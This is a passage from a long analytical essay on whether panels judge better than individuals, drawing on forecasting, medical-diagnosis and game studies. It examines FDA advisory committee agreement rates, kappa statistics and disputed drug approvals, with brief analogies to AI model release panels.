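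Teams also did well against pooled forecasts from people working separately. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* compared solo forecasters, teams and prediction markets, in which people trade contracts whose prices serve as probabilities. More than 2,400 people forecast 261 events. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the forecasts. But teams beat the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected the combined probabilities for systematic error. According to Penn Almanac's *Prediction Polls More Accurate Than Prediction Markets*, combining team forecasts with such an algorithm produced the most accurate predictions. Team members discussed their forecasts but did not have to agree. Superforecasters can't explain the teams' advantage, because the analysis excluded them, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists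 Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

### Doctors who never met

Medical researchers have mostly studied pooling without discussion. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) used the judgements of 101 American radiologists who had each examined mammograms alone. The mammograms came from a set of 182 whose cancer status was known. A single radiologist recalled 76.2% of the women with cancer for more tests, and 33.6% of those without it. The researchers drew radiologists at random to form imaginary groups, and counted a woman as recalled if enough members of the group would have recalled her.

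Groups of five caught 86.1% of cancers when the threshold was set to keep false alarms at about the same rate as for individuals. When it was set to keep the detection rate about the same instead, false alarms fell to 22.6%. Pooling reduced either error without increasing the other, as in the earlier calculations for independent judges. The groups also did better than their own best member, and the gains levelled off at about nine members.

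A group's pooled judgment isn't always better than its best member's. The Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses* describes research by Ralf Kurvers, one of Wolf's co-authors, and others on more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer. Groups could outperform their best doctor only if their members were similarly accurate. Otherwise, it was better to rely on the best doctor, as the theory of weighted votes also predicts.

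The mammogram study is good evidence for asking several experts, but it doesn't show that they should meet. Wolf and colleagues see the lack of contact as an advantage because it saves time and avoids groupthink. However, they didn't have the data to compare pooled readings with the consensus discussions that European clinics use when two radiologists disagree.

The online study by Barnett and colleagues covered 1,572 cases and a much wider range of illnesses. A doctor or group was counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among the top three on their list. Individuals were right 62.5% of the time, groups of two about 75% and groups of nine 85.6%. On cases in their own field, specialists were right 66.3% of the time, compared with 85.5% for groups of nine non-specialists. But individuals from other fields were right on 63.9% of the same cases, so specialists had only a small advantage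 over them. The result is therefore weak evidence about fields in which the best expert is far better than everyone else.

More recently, researchers have added AI models to these groups. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) found in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* that groups combining doctors and AI models diagnosed written cases most accurately. One would expect this if doctors and models tend to make different mistakes. A release panel might likewise gain from consulting a model, though the model could share its developer's blind spots, especially when judging a closely related system.

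### Groups in strategic games

Economists have also compared groups with individuals in games where each side's payoff depends on what the other does. Gary Charness and Matthias Sutter reviewed this research in *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (2012), as did Tamar Kugler, Edgar Kausel and Martin Kocher in *Are Groups More Rational than Individuals?* (2012). Both reviews conclude that groups usually come closer than individuals to the choices game theory predicts for rational, self-interested players.

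In these games, a better decision is often one that earns the group more money, even at someone else's expense. Groups reason further ahead, but they tend to cooperate less when cooperation is costly. If all the members of a release panel gain from a launch, better reasoning could help the panel serve the company without helping it protect the public.

### Feedback and shared goals

Most of these tasks made learning much easier than a release decision does. The Princeton students played the interest-rate game 40 times and saw the effects of their choices each quarter. The forecasters' questions stayed open for an average of 102 days and then had a clear answer. A release panel may judge only a few models a year and may not get such clear answers. In London, the weakest players improved the most, and they could see what their colleagues chose and what happened next. Without visible results,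 panel members would find it harder to tell which colleague to learn from.

The stakes were also small, and a mistake cost a student little money. People with more to lose might prepare more carefully, but might also be more reluctant to contradict a superior. The participants were students, volunteer forecasters and medical staff, and none had to judge whether a new technology was safe enough to release.

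Everyone in the interest-rate games had the same scoring rule, which set in advance how bad each kind of error was. A release panel has no such rule unless its members first agree on one.

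## How often the FDA follows its advisory committees

The FDA's advisory committees are much closer to a release panel than the students and volunteer forecasters in these experiments. Their members judge real products from incomplete evidence, and a mistake in either direction can lead to deaths. They vote in public, so researchers can compare hundreds of votes with what FDA officials then did. The usual measure is concordance, the share of cases in which the official's decision matches the committee's vote. Concordance can be high even if the committees have little influence and their advice is poor, though people often cite it as evidence of influence or good advice.

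### How a committee works

A 1972 law on the government's use of outside experts gave the FDA's advisory committees their current form, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, counts 31 committees. Their members include doctors, researchers, statisticians and representatives of patients, consumers and industry.

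Permanent members usually serve for several years, and the FDA adds temporary voting members for particular meetings. Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, examined 88 drug meetings, which typically had about 15 voters, and found that half of all the voters were temporary. The FDA therefore chooses many of a committee's voters when it knows which product they will judge.

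The FDA also chooses which products a committee sees. The division reviewing the product usually decides, as Relias Media's *More Transparency Might Bolster Trust in FDA Advisory Committees* explains. For a drug that nobody has marketed before, the FDA must either consult a committee or explain in writing why it didn't, according to Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. KFF Health News reports that the agency mainly consults committees about important new types of drug and especially difficult decisions, and often does so to settle disagreements among its staff.

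FDA reviewers study the application first and then decide what to ask the committee, which is not always whether to approve the product. Ma, Singh and colleagues, in *FDA Advisory Committee Outcomes*, counted 190 meetings about applications for new drugs between 2001 and 2010. Committees voted on approval at 63 of them, voted on some other question at 70, and did not vote at 57. At a typical meeting, the company and FDA staff present their evidence, members question them, the public may comment, and members then vote simultaneously, as they have since 2007.

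An advisory committee's vote does not bind the FDA. The health secretary has the legal power to approve a drug and delegates it, through the commissioner, to officials in the FDA centre that reviewed the application. The official who signs the decision has had months of advice from the FDA's own doctors, chemists and statisticians, and a day of it from the committee. Because the official has the help of a large staff, a disagreement with the committee is weak evidence of how a panel compares with a person working alone.

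### The counts of agreement

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) has the broadest sample, covering all the FDA's committee meetings from 2008 to 2015, including those on medical devices. The FDA's actions matched 78% of the 376 votes studied. In the 83 mismatches, the FDA was stricter than the committee 62 times and more lenient 21 times, according to *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019).

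In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) examined all 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug advisory committees from 2010 to 2021. They excluded meetings without a relevant vote, tied votes, votes replaced by later ones and a few cases they could not classify, which left 298 votes. The FDA's actions matched 262 of them, or 88%.

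| Count | Years of the votes | Votes compared | When the FDA's action was judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 2001–2010 | 63, on new drugs | No one-year limit | 87% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2008–2015 | 376, on drugs, devices and other products | Within a year | 78% |
| Daval and colleagues | 2010–2021 | 298, on drugs | By 30 November 2022 | 88% |
| Chaudhry and colleagues | 2017–2021 | 88, on drugs | Within a year | 85% |

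The consulting firm 3D Communications also counted how often the FDA agreed with its committees on applications for drugs, biologics (products made from living material, such as vaccines) and devices from 2017 to 2022 (described in Gingery, *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions*, 2023). The FDA agreed 86% of the time and approved a product after a negative vote only six times.

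Some of the variation comes from how the studies counted tied votes. Chaudhry and colleagues counted three ties as disagreements, while Daval and colleagues left ties out. Without the ties, Chaudhry's figure would also be 88%.

The length of the follow-up matters more. A committee has to vote on the evidence available that day. The FDA can ask the company for more data or another study and decide later (BioWorld, 2019). If a committee votes yes and the FDA asks for another trial, a researcher who checks after a year will record a disagreement, even if the FDA approves the drug the year after. Of the 62 cases in which Zhang and colleagues found the FDA stricter than its committee, 48 concerned new products, and the FDA later approved 29 of those. Counting the 29 as agreements would raise the overall agreement rate from 78% to 86%.

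A longer follow-up can also turn agreements into disagreements, because the FDA eventually approves some drugs that a committee voted against. Daval and colleagues' figures for new drugs show both effects. A year after the vote, the FDA had approved 85% of the drugs that committees had supported and had not approved 88% of those they had opposed. By November 2022, it had approved 97% of the supported drugs and had still not approved 67% of the opposed ones. Overall agreement rose only from 86% to 88% because the two shifts nearly cancelled out.

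Genevieve Kanter, a health policy researcher, thinks the later figures show a bias towards approval. *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says* (Craven, 2023; "adcomm" means advisory committee) quotes her suggestion that the FDA is really asking, "What is preventing this drug from being approved right now?" But the one-year figures show no such bias, and approvals after a negative vote typically came nearly two years later, when companies may have had new evidence. Six drugs went back to a committee, which reversed its earlier vote each time. In most other cases the FDA did not reconvene the committee, so nobody knows whether its members would have changed their minds.

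The length of follow-up also explains why two studies seem to conflict over whether the FDA or its committees are more cautious. Zhang and colleagues report that the FDA was stricter in 75% of disagreements, while Daval and colleagues conclude that it was more likely than its advisers to favour approval. Yet after one year, Daval's data include 30 disagreements on new drugs, and the FDA was stricter in 22 of them, or 73%. Officials departed from 15% of favourable votes and 12% of unfavourable ones, so they were only slightly more likely to reject a committee's yes than its no. Most disagreements involved favourable votes mainly because most votes were favourable.

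Brennan reports that Zhang's sample included 27 votes on safety measures, such as a new warning or a withdrawal from the market, and that the FDA departed from 13 of them. In 12 of those 13, it had failed to take a recommended measure within a year. Zhang suggested that the FDA may have held back to protect its credibility, since it tended to avoid new actions of any kind. These votes are too few to explain why overall agreement was lower than in other studies. Excluding them would raise it only to 80%.

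A gap remains even for new products judged after one year, with agreement of 79% in Zhang's sample and 86% in Daval's. Zhang's sample included devices and earlier years. When a meeting had several votes, Zhang and colleagues chose a single question, while Daval and colleagues counted the meeting as favourable if any relevant question won a majority. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap.

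Zhang and colleagues also found that the FDA followed a committee more often when more of its members agreed. Officials may give more weight to a unanimous vote, which is mathematically justified if members vote independently. But the same pattern would appear if strong evidence persuaded most of the committee and the official separately.

### Agreement by chance

Two deciders who both approve most drugs will often agree even if neither pays any attention to the other. Suppose that a committee votes for 90 drugs out of 100, and that an official who never looks at the votes also approves 90, chosen without regard to the committee's reasons. On average, their decisions would fall like this:

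| | Official approves | Official does not approve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee votes for | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Committee votes against | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The official and the committee agree on 82 of 100 drugs, a higher rate than Zhang and colleagues found for the FDA, but the official rejected only one of the ten drugs the committee opposed. An official who approved every drug would agree with this committee 90% of the time.

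Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

The agreement expected by chance depends on how often each side says yes. Here it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, which equals the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. If the two sides always agreed, kappa would be 1.

The same calculation for the FDA's real decisions on new drugs gives much higher values:

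| | Vote for, approved | Vote for, not approved | Vote against, approved | Vote against, not approved | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 43 | 6 | 2 | 12 | 87% | 62% | 0.67 |
| Daval and colleagues, after one year | 127 | 22 | 8 | 58 | 86% | 55% | 0.69 |
| Daval and colleagues, by November 2022 | 142 | 5 | 20 | 40 | 88% | 62% | 0.68 |

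The FDA's decisions track the committees' votes, and the high approval rate explains only part of the agreement. In Daval's data, raw agreement rose between the first year and November 2022, but kappa fell very slightly because the FDA had by then approved a larger share of the drugs.

Kappa still gives almost no information about accuracy. If every drug has one right answer, then exactly one side was right about each of the 14% of drugs on which the FDA and the committees disagreed after a year. On the other 86%, both were right or both were wrong. The average accuracy of the two could be anywhere from 7% to 93%. Nobody thinks it is near the bottom of that range, but only what happened to the drugs afterwards can provide evidence for that.

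### Why officials and committees agree

The official and the committee rely largely on the same clinical trials and the same briefing papers from the company and FDA reviewers. If each were right 92.5% of the time and their errors were independent, they would agree on 86% of drugs without either influencing the other. They could agree just as often while being far less accurate if misleading trials led both to the same mistakes.

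The wording of the question can also make the FDA and its committee more likely to agree. FDA staff write the question, and Daval and colleagues found that the wording varied substantially even when the regulatory issue was the same. Some committees voted on whether the evidence supported approval, and others on whether the FDA should delay approval until a trial had finished. Members may agree that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for some patients but not recommend approval for all the patients the company wants to treat. An official who knows this can ask the question more likely to produce the preferred answer. A yes-or-no count also leaves out any hesitation members expressed when explaining their votes, as Zhang acknowledged in Brennan's report.

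The agreement rate also depends on which drugs the FDA refers to committees. It will understate how often outside experts would agree with the FDA in general if the agency refers only the hardest cases, and overstate it if the agency avoids committees that it expects to object. Ma and colleagues doubt that the FDA was mainly referring clear approvals or clear rejections, since committees voted for 78% of the drugs in their sample and the FDA approved a similar share of applications overall. This is weak evidence, because a set of borderline drugs could easily have the same approval rate as a set of clear-cut ones.

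Finally, one side may defer to the other, and the rate of agreement does not show which. Daval and colleagues suggest that advisers may persuade the FDA or correctly predict what it was already going to do, or that the FDA may organise meetings to favour the decision it wants. Committee members who read in the briefing papers that FDA reviewers doubt a drug may become more doubtful themselves. If a committee supports approval and the FDA approves the drug, the case counts as agreement whether the committee changed an official's mind or the official had settled on approval months before.

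None of these counts includes a record of what the official intended before the meeting, so they can't measure a committee's influence. Robert Califf, who led the FDA under President Biden, told the trade publication Pink Sheet that committees would have no reason to meet if the FDA agreed with them every time. But even perfect agreement wouldn't prove him right, because the FDA would also agree every time if the committee always changed the official's mind.

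### The fall in referrals

The share of new drugs that committees reviewed grew until about 2011 but had fallen sharply by 2020. Ma and colleagues found that committees had considered 33% of the new drugs the FDA approved in 2001–2005 and 41% of those approved in 2006–2010. Public Citizen, citing a study by Daval and others at Harvard, puts the share at 55% in 2010, 59% in 2011, 8% in 2020 and 6% in 2021. Craven (2022), in *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased*, reports that over the whole period 114 of 482 newly approved drugs had gone to a committee first. Ten of the 114 had received a negative vote.

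The total number of drug committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021, and the number with votes on approving a new drug fell from 26 to 8. The FDA agreed with the committees at a fairly steady rate over these years, but that rate covers only the decisions on which the FDA consulted them, which were a shrinking part of its work. By 2021, FDA officials were approving more than nine in ten new drugs with the advice of their own staff and no vote from an outside panel.

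Daval and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The FDA may have become more selective because meetings take a lot of time and money to prepare, or it may have come to rely more on its own reviews and on other experts. The pandemic may also have disrupted some meetings, although the FDA could hold them online. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a 2026 review of research on the FDA, suggests that the agency avoids reconvening committees before controversial reversals to protect its reputation. The pattern is consistent with all of these explanations, and counts of meetings do not establish the FDA's motives. Daval and colleagues have called on the FDA to publish criteria for referring drugs, which would let outsiders check whether it applies them consistently.

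Doubts about voting also predate the Trump administration's changes. In January 2024, Califf said that committees did not need to vote at most meetings (Eglovitch, 2024, *Califf says major effort underway to reform advisory committee meetings*). He still saw a place for votes on individual drugs when the data were unclear and the FDA had to decide.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said the agency wanted to stop asking committees to review and vote on individual drugs. KFF Health News reports that he considered such meetings redundant and a lot of work. He wanted committees to consider broader questions instead, such as which outcomes drug trials for a particular disease should measure. The FDA had also begun to publish its drug rejection letters as it sent them, and Tidmarsh argued that these gave the public similar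 insight into its reasoning.

Peter Lurie, a former associate commissioner, replied that a rejection letter explains a decision the FDA has already made, while a committee meeting invites advice before it decides. Meetings can therefore improve accuracy as well as openness, because an outside expert who spots a flaw can still prevent a mistake rather than just embarrass the agency afterward. Publishing rejection letters also doesn't reveal the reasoning behind a wrongful approval.

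The FDA held seven advisory committee meetings between President Trump's return to office in January 2025 and that September, compared with 22 in the same months of 2024. Commissioner Marty Makary partly replaced these meetings with panels of scientists he had chosen, on subjects such as antidepressants and hormone replacement therapy. Advisory committees must deliberate in public, and the FDA has traditionally vetted their members for expertise and bias. Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research group and attended the hormone panel, said that the FDA had called it hastily and gave the public no chance to review the materials or comment. She also said that Makary wanted to remove a warning from the treatment and had filled the panel with people who agreed with him. If so, the panel was almost certain to support him, and its support is not evidence about whether the warning should be removed.

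FDA officials also departed from committee votes more often in 2025. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports that the investment bank Jefferies counted three departures in seven cases, compared with a rate of 16% in 2020–2024. In two of the three, the FDA approved a drug that the committee had opposed. If the rate had stayed at 16%, there would still have been about a 9% chance of three or more departures in seven cases, so the count is only weak evidence that the FDA had become less willing to take advice.

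In June 2025, Makary also announced a faster route to approval, the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher. It aimed to cut reviews from 10–12 months to one or two months for products that served national priorities such as affordability or domestic manufacturing. The first nine companies received vouchers in October, and the first approval followed on 9 December, according to the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*. A review team made its own recommendation, a council of FDA staff from several disciplines discussed it with senior leaders, and the centre responsible for the product formally kept the final decision, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026).

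The voucher council was also a panel, but an internal one, much more like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group than an advisory committee. It could combine several kinds of expertise quickly, but it held no public vote that outsiders could compare with the decision. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *This Week* that by December 2025 some FDA staff were worried that politics might be influencing the programme.

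The programme faltered after Makary resigned in May 2026. McGovern cites a Reuters report of 12 November that the FDA had shelved it and had awarded no vouchers since he left. The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, says the pilot programme is continuing. The FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs with vouchers, five of them after Makary left. Reuters reported that the two most recent approvals had not gone through the council, and that career scientists had taken back control of the timetable for the nine drugs still in the programme.

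By July 2026, the FDA had returned to asking committees about individual products. That month, one committee met to vote on therapies for Duchenne muscular dystrophy and melanoma (RAPS, *This Week at FDA*). Another narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides, short chains of amino acids that some people take as unapproved drugs. Fidler (2026) notes in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* that there was little substantive evidence that they were safe or beneficial. A few weeks earlier, Perrone (2026) had reported that the panel would include experts who promote peptides (*FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*). Changing a few members can reverse a close vote, though this doesn't prove that the appointments decided this one.

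On 30 September 2026 the FDA (2026) began a nationwide search for new committee members and called the committees "a cornerstone" of its regulatory process, a year after Tidmarsh said he didn't think their reviews of individual drugs were needed. Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner who announced the search, has since resigned, effective 4 December. Sara Brenner succeeds him, also as acting commissioner (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). The FDA still decides which drugs the committees see, so she could keep them busy or let them lapse again without any change in the law.

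## Whether the panel or the official was right

Finding out who was right when the FDA and a committee disagreed requires following the drugs afterwards and defining "right". A decision can be judged by its results or by whether the reasoning was sound at the time.

### Results and reasoning

A reasonable decision can turn out badly, as the FDA's refusal of the diabetes drug dapagliflozin did. In 2011 an advisory committee voted 9–6 against the drug. Nine of about 5,500 patients taking it in trials had developed bladder cancer, compared with one of about 3,200 in the comparison groups. The FDA refused the drug in January 2012, then approved it two years later after a second committee had voted 13–1 in favour. A much larger trial later found no increase in bladder cancer, and another found that the drug reduced deaths among people with heart failure. The refusal kept a valuable drug from patients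 for two years, but the cancer figures were a serious warning, and it was reasonable for the FDA to ask for more data.

A single result is weak evidence about the reasoning behind it. Suppose that a careful official approves only drugs with a 90% chance of working, and a careless one approves the same number of drugs with a 30% chance. If one of these drugs works, the chance that the careful official approved it is 75%, and if it fails, the chance is still 12.5%.

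### What disagreements reveal

Only the cases where a committee and an official disagree can show which of them judges better, and these are a small share of all cases. If they disagree on 14% of new drugs and the committee is right in 70% of those cases, its overall accuracy is only 5.6 percentage points higher than the official's.

Some disagreements are also much easier to check than others. Later trials can test a drug that an official approved over a committee's objection, but when an official refuses a drug or holds back a model, we seldom find out whether that was right. In 2018 a committee voted 12–8 for volanesorsen, a treatment for a rare disorder of blood fats, and Daval and colleagues list it among the five drugs that the FDA had never approved despite a favourable vote. European regulators approved it in 2019 with close monitoring for a dangerous fall in blood platelets, which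 suggests the case was close but doesn't settle whether the committee or the FDA was right.

Even for approved drugs, the evidence can take years to arrive. Many of the disputed drugs came through accelerated approval, which lets the FDA rely on a surrogate measure, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. *OIG raises concerns about accelerated approval pathway* (Craven, 2022) reports that companies had completed these trials for half of the 278 drug applications approved this way since 1992, and that the completed trials took four years on average. Some harms take even longer to appear. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* gives the example of the Lap-Band, a weight-loss device whose trials had followed patients for two years. Some committee members warned that this was too short,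 and severe complications often appeared after about ten years.

### Following up the votes

The same study's counts of withdrawals and new boxed warnings are the best available evidence on drugs that a committee and the FDA both supported. Over the whole period, 5% of these drugs later left the market because of safety problems or lack of effect. The counts probably miss some mistakes, because an ineffective drug can stay on sale for years if nobody retests it. They also leave out drugs that the FDA approved against a committee's advice, so they cannot show whether agreement made mistakes less likely.

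Brennan reports from Zhang and colleagues' study that the FDA later approved 29 of the 48 new products it had at first declined despite a favourable committee vote. The FDA may have approved a different proposal from the one the committee saw, with a new trial behind it, a lower dose or a narrower group of patients, so the later approvals don't show that the committees were right and the FDA was merely slow. For example, a committee voted 13–7 for the weight-loss drug Contrave in 2010, but the FDA refused it until the company had begun a large trial of its effects on the heart. The FDA approved Contrave in 2014 with evidence that the committee had lacked.

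The other 19 products do not prove the FDA right either, because a company may abandon a good drug when it cannot afford another trial. In both groups, the FDA's decision is tested against a later decision by the FDA itself, so the check is not independent.

Canen and Iaryczower estimated committees' accuracy without using later results. They inferred the strength of the evidence from the answers members heard, and members' tolerance for each kind of error from their votes. They put the chance of a correct recommendation above 80% for seven of 15 committees and below 50% for four. The four low scores came almost entirely from members' preferences rather than poor information. Each of those committees did exceptionally well with either good products or bad ones, and poorly with the other kind. For instance, a committee that rejects nearly everything will be right about the bad drugs but wrong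 about most of the good ones.

### Five approvals against the vote

Craven lists ten new drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2021 after an advisory committee voted against them. In half of these cases, an official did not really overrule a panel. The FDA first refused roflumilast, florbetapir, omacetaxine, flibanserin and oliceridine, as the committees had advised, and approved them only after the companies had done more work. Florbetapir's committee had wanted better training for the doctors who would read brain scans made with the drug, and the company developed a training programme.

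The FDA approved the other five within eight months of the vote, all through accelerated approval:

| Drug | Committee's vote | FDA approval | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olaparib, for ovarian cancer | 11–2 to wait for a trial | 2014, for a different group of patients | The trial succeeded, but the company withdrew the 2014 use in 2022 after another trial suggested shorter survival |
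| Panobinostat, for multiple myeloma | 5–2 against | 2015, for a narrower group | The company gave up the approval in 2022 without completing the required trials |
| Eteplirsen, for Duchenne muscular dystrophy | 7–6 against | 2016 | The required trial ran years late |
| Selinexor, for multiple myeloma | 8–5 to wait for a trial | 2019 | The trial succeeded |
| Aducanumab, for Alzheimer's disease | 10–0 against, one uncertain | 2021 | The company stopped selling it in 2024 and ended the required trial early |

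Selinexor gives the official the most support. Critics had objected to its toxicity, and Brennan cites an 8.9% rate of fatal side effects in the trial behind the approval. The later trial found that adding selinexor to another treatment delayed the cancer from growing again, although its patients had generally received fewer earlier treatments than those in the 2019 approval. Olaparib's record is mixed, and for the remaining three drugs no completed trial had confirmed a benefit when the companies gave up or the inspectors last reported. That favours the committees, although it doesn't show that the three drugs had no benefit.

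### Aducanumab

Biogen stopped its two large trials of aducanumab in March 2019, after an independent analysis indicated that they were unlikely to succeed. Fuller data then showed a benefit in one trial and none in the other. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report by the House Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce committees, found that FDA staff and Biogen held at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges over the following year. They also wrote the advisory committee's briefing document together, although FDA statisticians disagreed with the document's favourable view of the drug. Advisory committee members called the FDA's analysis "terrifically one-sided", according to Pink Sheet's *What Did US FDA Do Wrong In Its Review Of Aducanumab*.

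In April 2021 an internal council of FDA experts also gave an unfavourable opinion. The FDA had been considering ordinary approval for nine months, but it switched to accelerated approval, relying on the drug's removal of amyloid plaque from the brain. It reviewed the drug on that basis for three weeks before deciding. Citeline's *Woodcock Attributes Aduhelm Approval Controversy To ‘Process Problems’* reports that Janet Woodcock, then acting commissioner, defended the evidence as "very, very solid" and said that the committee had never voted on accelerated approval. It had not, but the FDA could have called the committee back and asked. *FDA’s adcomm process needs reform, researchers say* (Schneider, 2022) notes that Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor, resigned from the committee in protest.

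Biogen gave commercial reasons for taking the drug off the market in 2024, so its withdrawal doesn't show that the committee was right. Later research has strengthened part of the FDA's case. According to Citeline's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong*, FDA reviewers had pointed to early data on two other drugs that remove amyloid, now called lecanemab and donanemab. Both later slowed mental decline modestly in large trials and won unanimous committee votes. Amyloid removal therefore looks more credible as a surrogate measure than it did in 2021, although aducanumab never passed a confirmatory trial.

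The FDA's reasoning is easier to criticise than the result. The agency approved the drug for everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although Biogen had tested it only in people in the early stages. The agency narrowed the label a month later.

### Eteplirsen

Woodcock had made a similar decision in 2016, when she led the FDA's drug centre. Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy lack a working form of dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle, and most die young. Sarepta had tested its drug eteplirsen's effect on walking in only 12 boys, whom it compared with past patients. In a separate group, average dystrophin had risen from 0.16% to 0.44% of the normal level after 48 weeks. The committee decided by one vote that Sarepta had not shown that the drug raised dystrophin enough to be likely to help patients.

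Woodcock thought that even a small rise was reasonably likely to help, and that the law allowed flexibility for a rare and fatal disease. Ellis Unger, a senior official who had reviewed the drug, appealed her decision, but the commissioner, Robert Califf, let it stand. Woodcock and Unger disagreed mainly about how much uncertainty to accept, and the committee had also split almost evenly on that question.

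More than eight years later, the trial meant to settle the matter was still incomplete. In November 2025 Sarepta reported that a trial of two drugs closely related to eteplirsen had missed its main goal, which is discouraging but indirect evidence. Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *This Pittsburgh man with a rare form of muscular dystrophy* (2026) profiles Billy Ellsworth, an eteplirsen patient who is "bucking the odds". The disease advances at different speeds in different people, so one patient can't show what the drug does.

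In *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) was concerned about three drugs, aducanumab, eteplirsen and Makena. The FDA had approved all three despite concerns from its own reviewers, an advisory committee or both. It withdrew Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, in 2023 after a larger trial found no benefit. The inspector general recommended that the FDA define when its internal council on accelerated approval must give advice. BioPharma Dive reports that the suggested triggers included a split among reviewers and serious concerns from an advisory committee. The FDA disagreed, and HHS OIG closed the recommendation as unimplemented in May 2026.

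### Elevidys

In May 2023 an advisory committee voted 8–6 for accelerated approval of Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, although FDA reviewers opposed it. Peter Marks, who led the FDA's centre for vaccines and gene therapies, overruled the reviewers and gave the therapy its first approval, for boys aged four and five. That October a trial with 125 boys missed its main goal. Treated boys scored 0.65 points better on a 34-point scale of movement, a difference that chance could explain.

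In June 2024 Marks nevertheless extended the approval to most patients aged four and over, including those who could no longer walk. He relied on secondary results, such as how quickly boys could stand up. He again overruled his staff, this time without a committee meeting.

In 2025 two teenagers who could not walk died of liver failure after treatment. The FDA, which Marks had left that spring, asked Sarepta to stop shipments in July, then allowed treatment to resume for patients who could walk. In November it removed patients who could not walk from the label and added a boxed warning. Both teenagers had become eligible through the 2024 extension, so their deaths count against that decision much more than against the approval the committee had supported. The extension was also harder to justify at the time, because the main trial had already missed its goal and had included only boys who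 could walk.

### AMX0035

The committee changed its mind about AMX0035, a treatment for the fatal nerve disease ALS. A trial with 137 patients had found that the drug slowed loss of function by about 2.3 points on a 48-point scale over 24 weeks. In March 2022 the committee voted 6–4 that this was not enough. The FDA reconvened the committee in September, when the company presented further analyses but no new trial. Billy Dunn, the FDA's head of neuroscience, who had also overseen the aducanumab review, asked whether the company would withdraw the drug if a larger trial then under way failed. The company said it would, and the committee voted 7–2 in favour.

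The FDA approved the drug that month. In March 2024 the larger trial, with 664 patients, found no benefit, and the company withdrew the drug in April. Judged by that result, the committee was wrong to change its initial position.

The panel's reasoning in September may still have been sound. The drug appeared fairly safe, patients had few alternatives, and the company's promise to withdraw it limited the harm a mistake could do. A sensible person could accept weaker evidence on those terms than for a drug that would stay on sale indefinitely. But the promise depended on the company's good faith, and the approved drug cost patients and insurers about $158,000 a year.

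### A stricter official, and two rounds of agreement

The FDA was right to be stricter than its advisers about muraglitazar, a diabetes drug. In September 2005 a committee voted 8–1 to approve it for use on its own. The next month the FDA declined to approve it and asked for more information about risks to the heart. Two days after the drug's makers announced this, Steven Nissen and two colleagues published an analysis of the trial data, reporting that 1.47% of patients on the drug had died or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 0.67% of the other patients. The makers abandoned the drug in 2006. There were few such cases, and nobody ran the large trial that would have settled whether the drug caused them, but the committee had overlooked a warning in data it already had.

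Committees can also be more lenient about drugs already on sale. In 2021 one committee reviewed six uses of cancer drugs whose confirmatory trials had not shown a benefit, and advised the FDA to end only two. The FDA later requested the withdrawal of two more, both for atezolizumab, according to Daval and colleagues.

The committee and the FDA agreed both times they reviewed lorcaserin, a weight-loss drug. In 2010 the committee voted 9–5 against it, partly because it had caused tumours in rats, and the FDA refused it. Two years later, after the company had submitted more evidence, the committee voted 18–4 in favour and the FDA approved it. A trial with about 12,000 patients later found cancer in 7.7% of those taking lorcaserin and 7.1% of those taking a placebo. The FDA asked the company to withdraw the drug in February 2020. The committee and the FDA also opposed dapagliflozin at first and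 later supported it, but the approval looks right in that case, whereas with lorcaserin the original refusal does.

### What other arrangements would have done

The cases can be rerun, roughly, under different rules. This table assumes that everyone would have voted the same way whatever the rule:

| Decision | Committee | Official | If the vote had been binding | If both had to agree | Later evidence |
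|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muraglitazar, 2005 | For | Against | Approved | Refused | Signs of harm to the heart |
| Eteplirsen, 2016 | Against | For | Refused | Refused | Benefit unconfirmed |
| Selinexor, 2019 | Against | For | Delayed | Delayed | Later trial succeeded |
| Aducanumab, 2021 | Against | For | Refused | Refused | Benefit unconfirmed |
| Dapagliflozin, 2012 | Against | Against | Refused | Refused | Valuable drug |
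| Lorcaserin, 2012 | For | For | Approved | Approved | Possible cancer risk |
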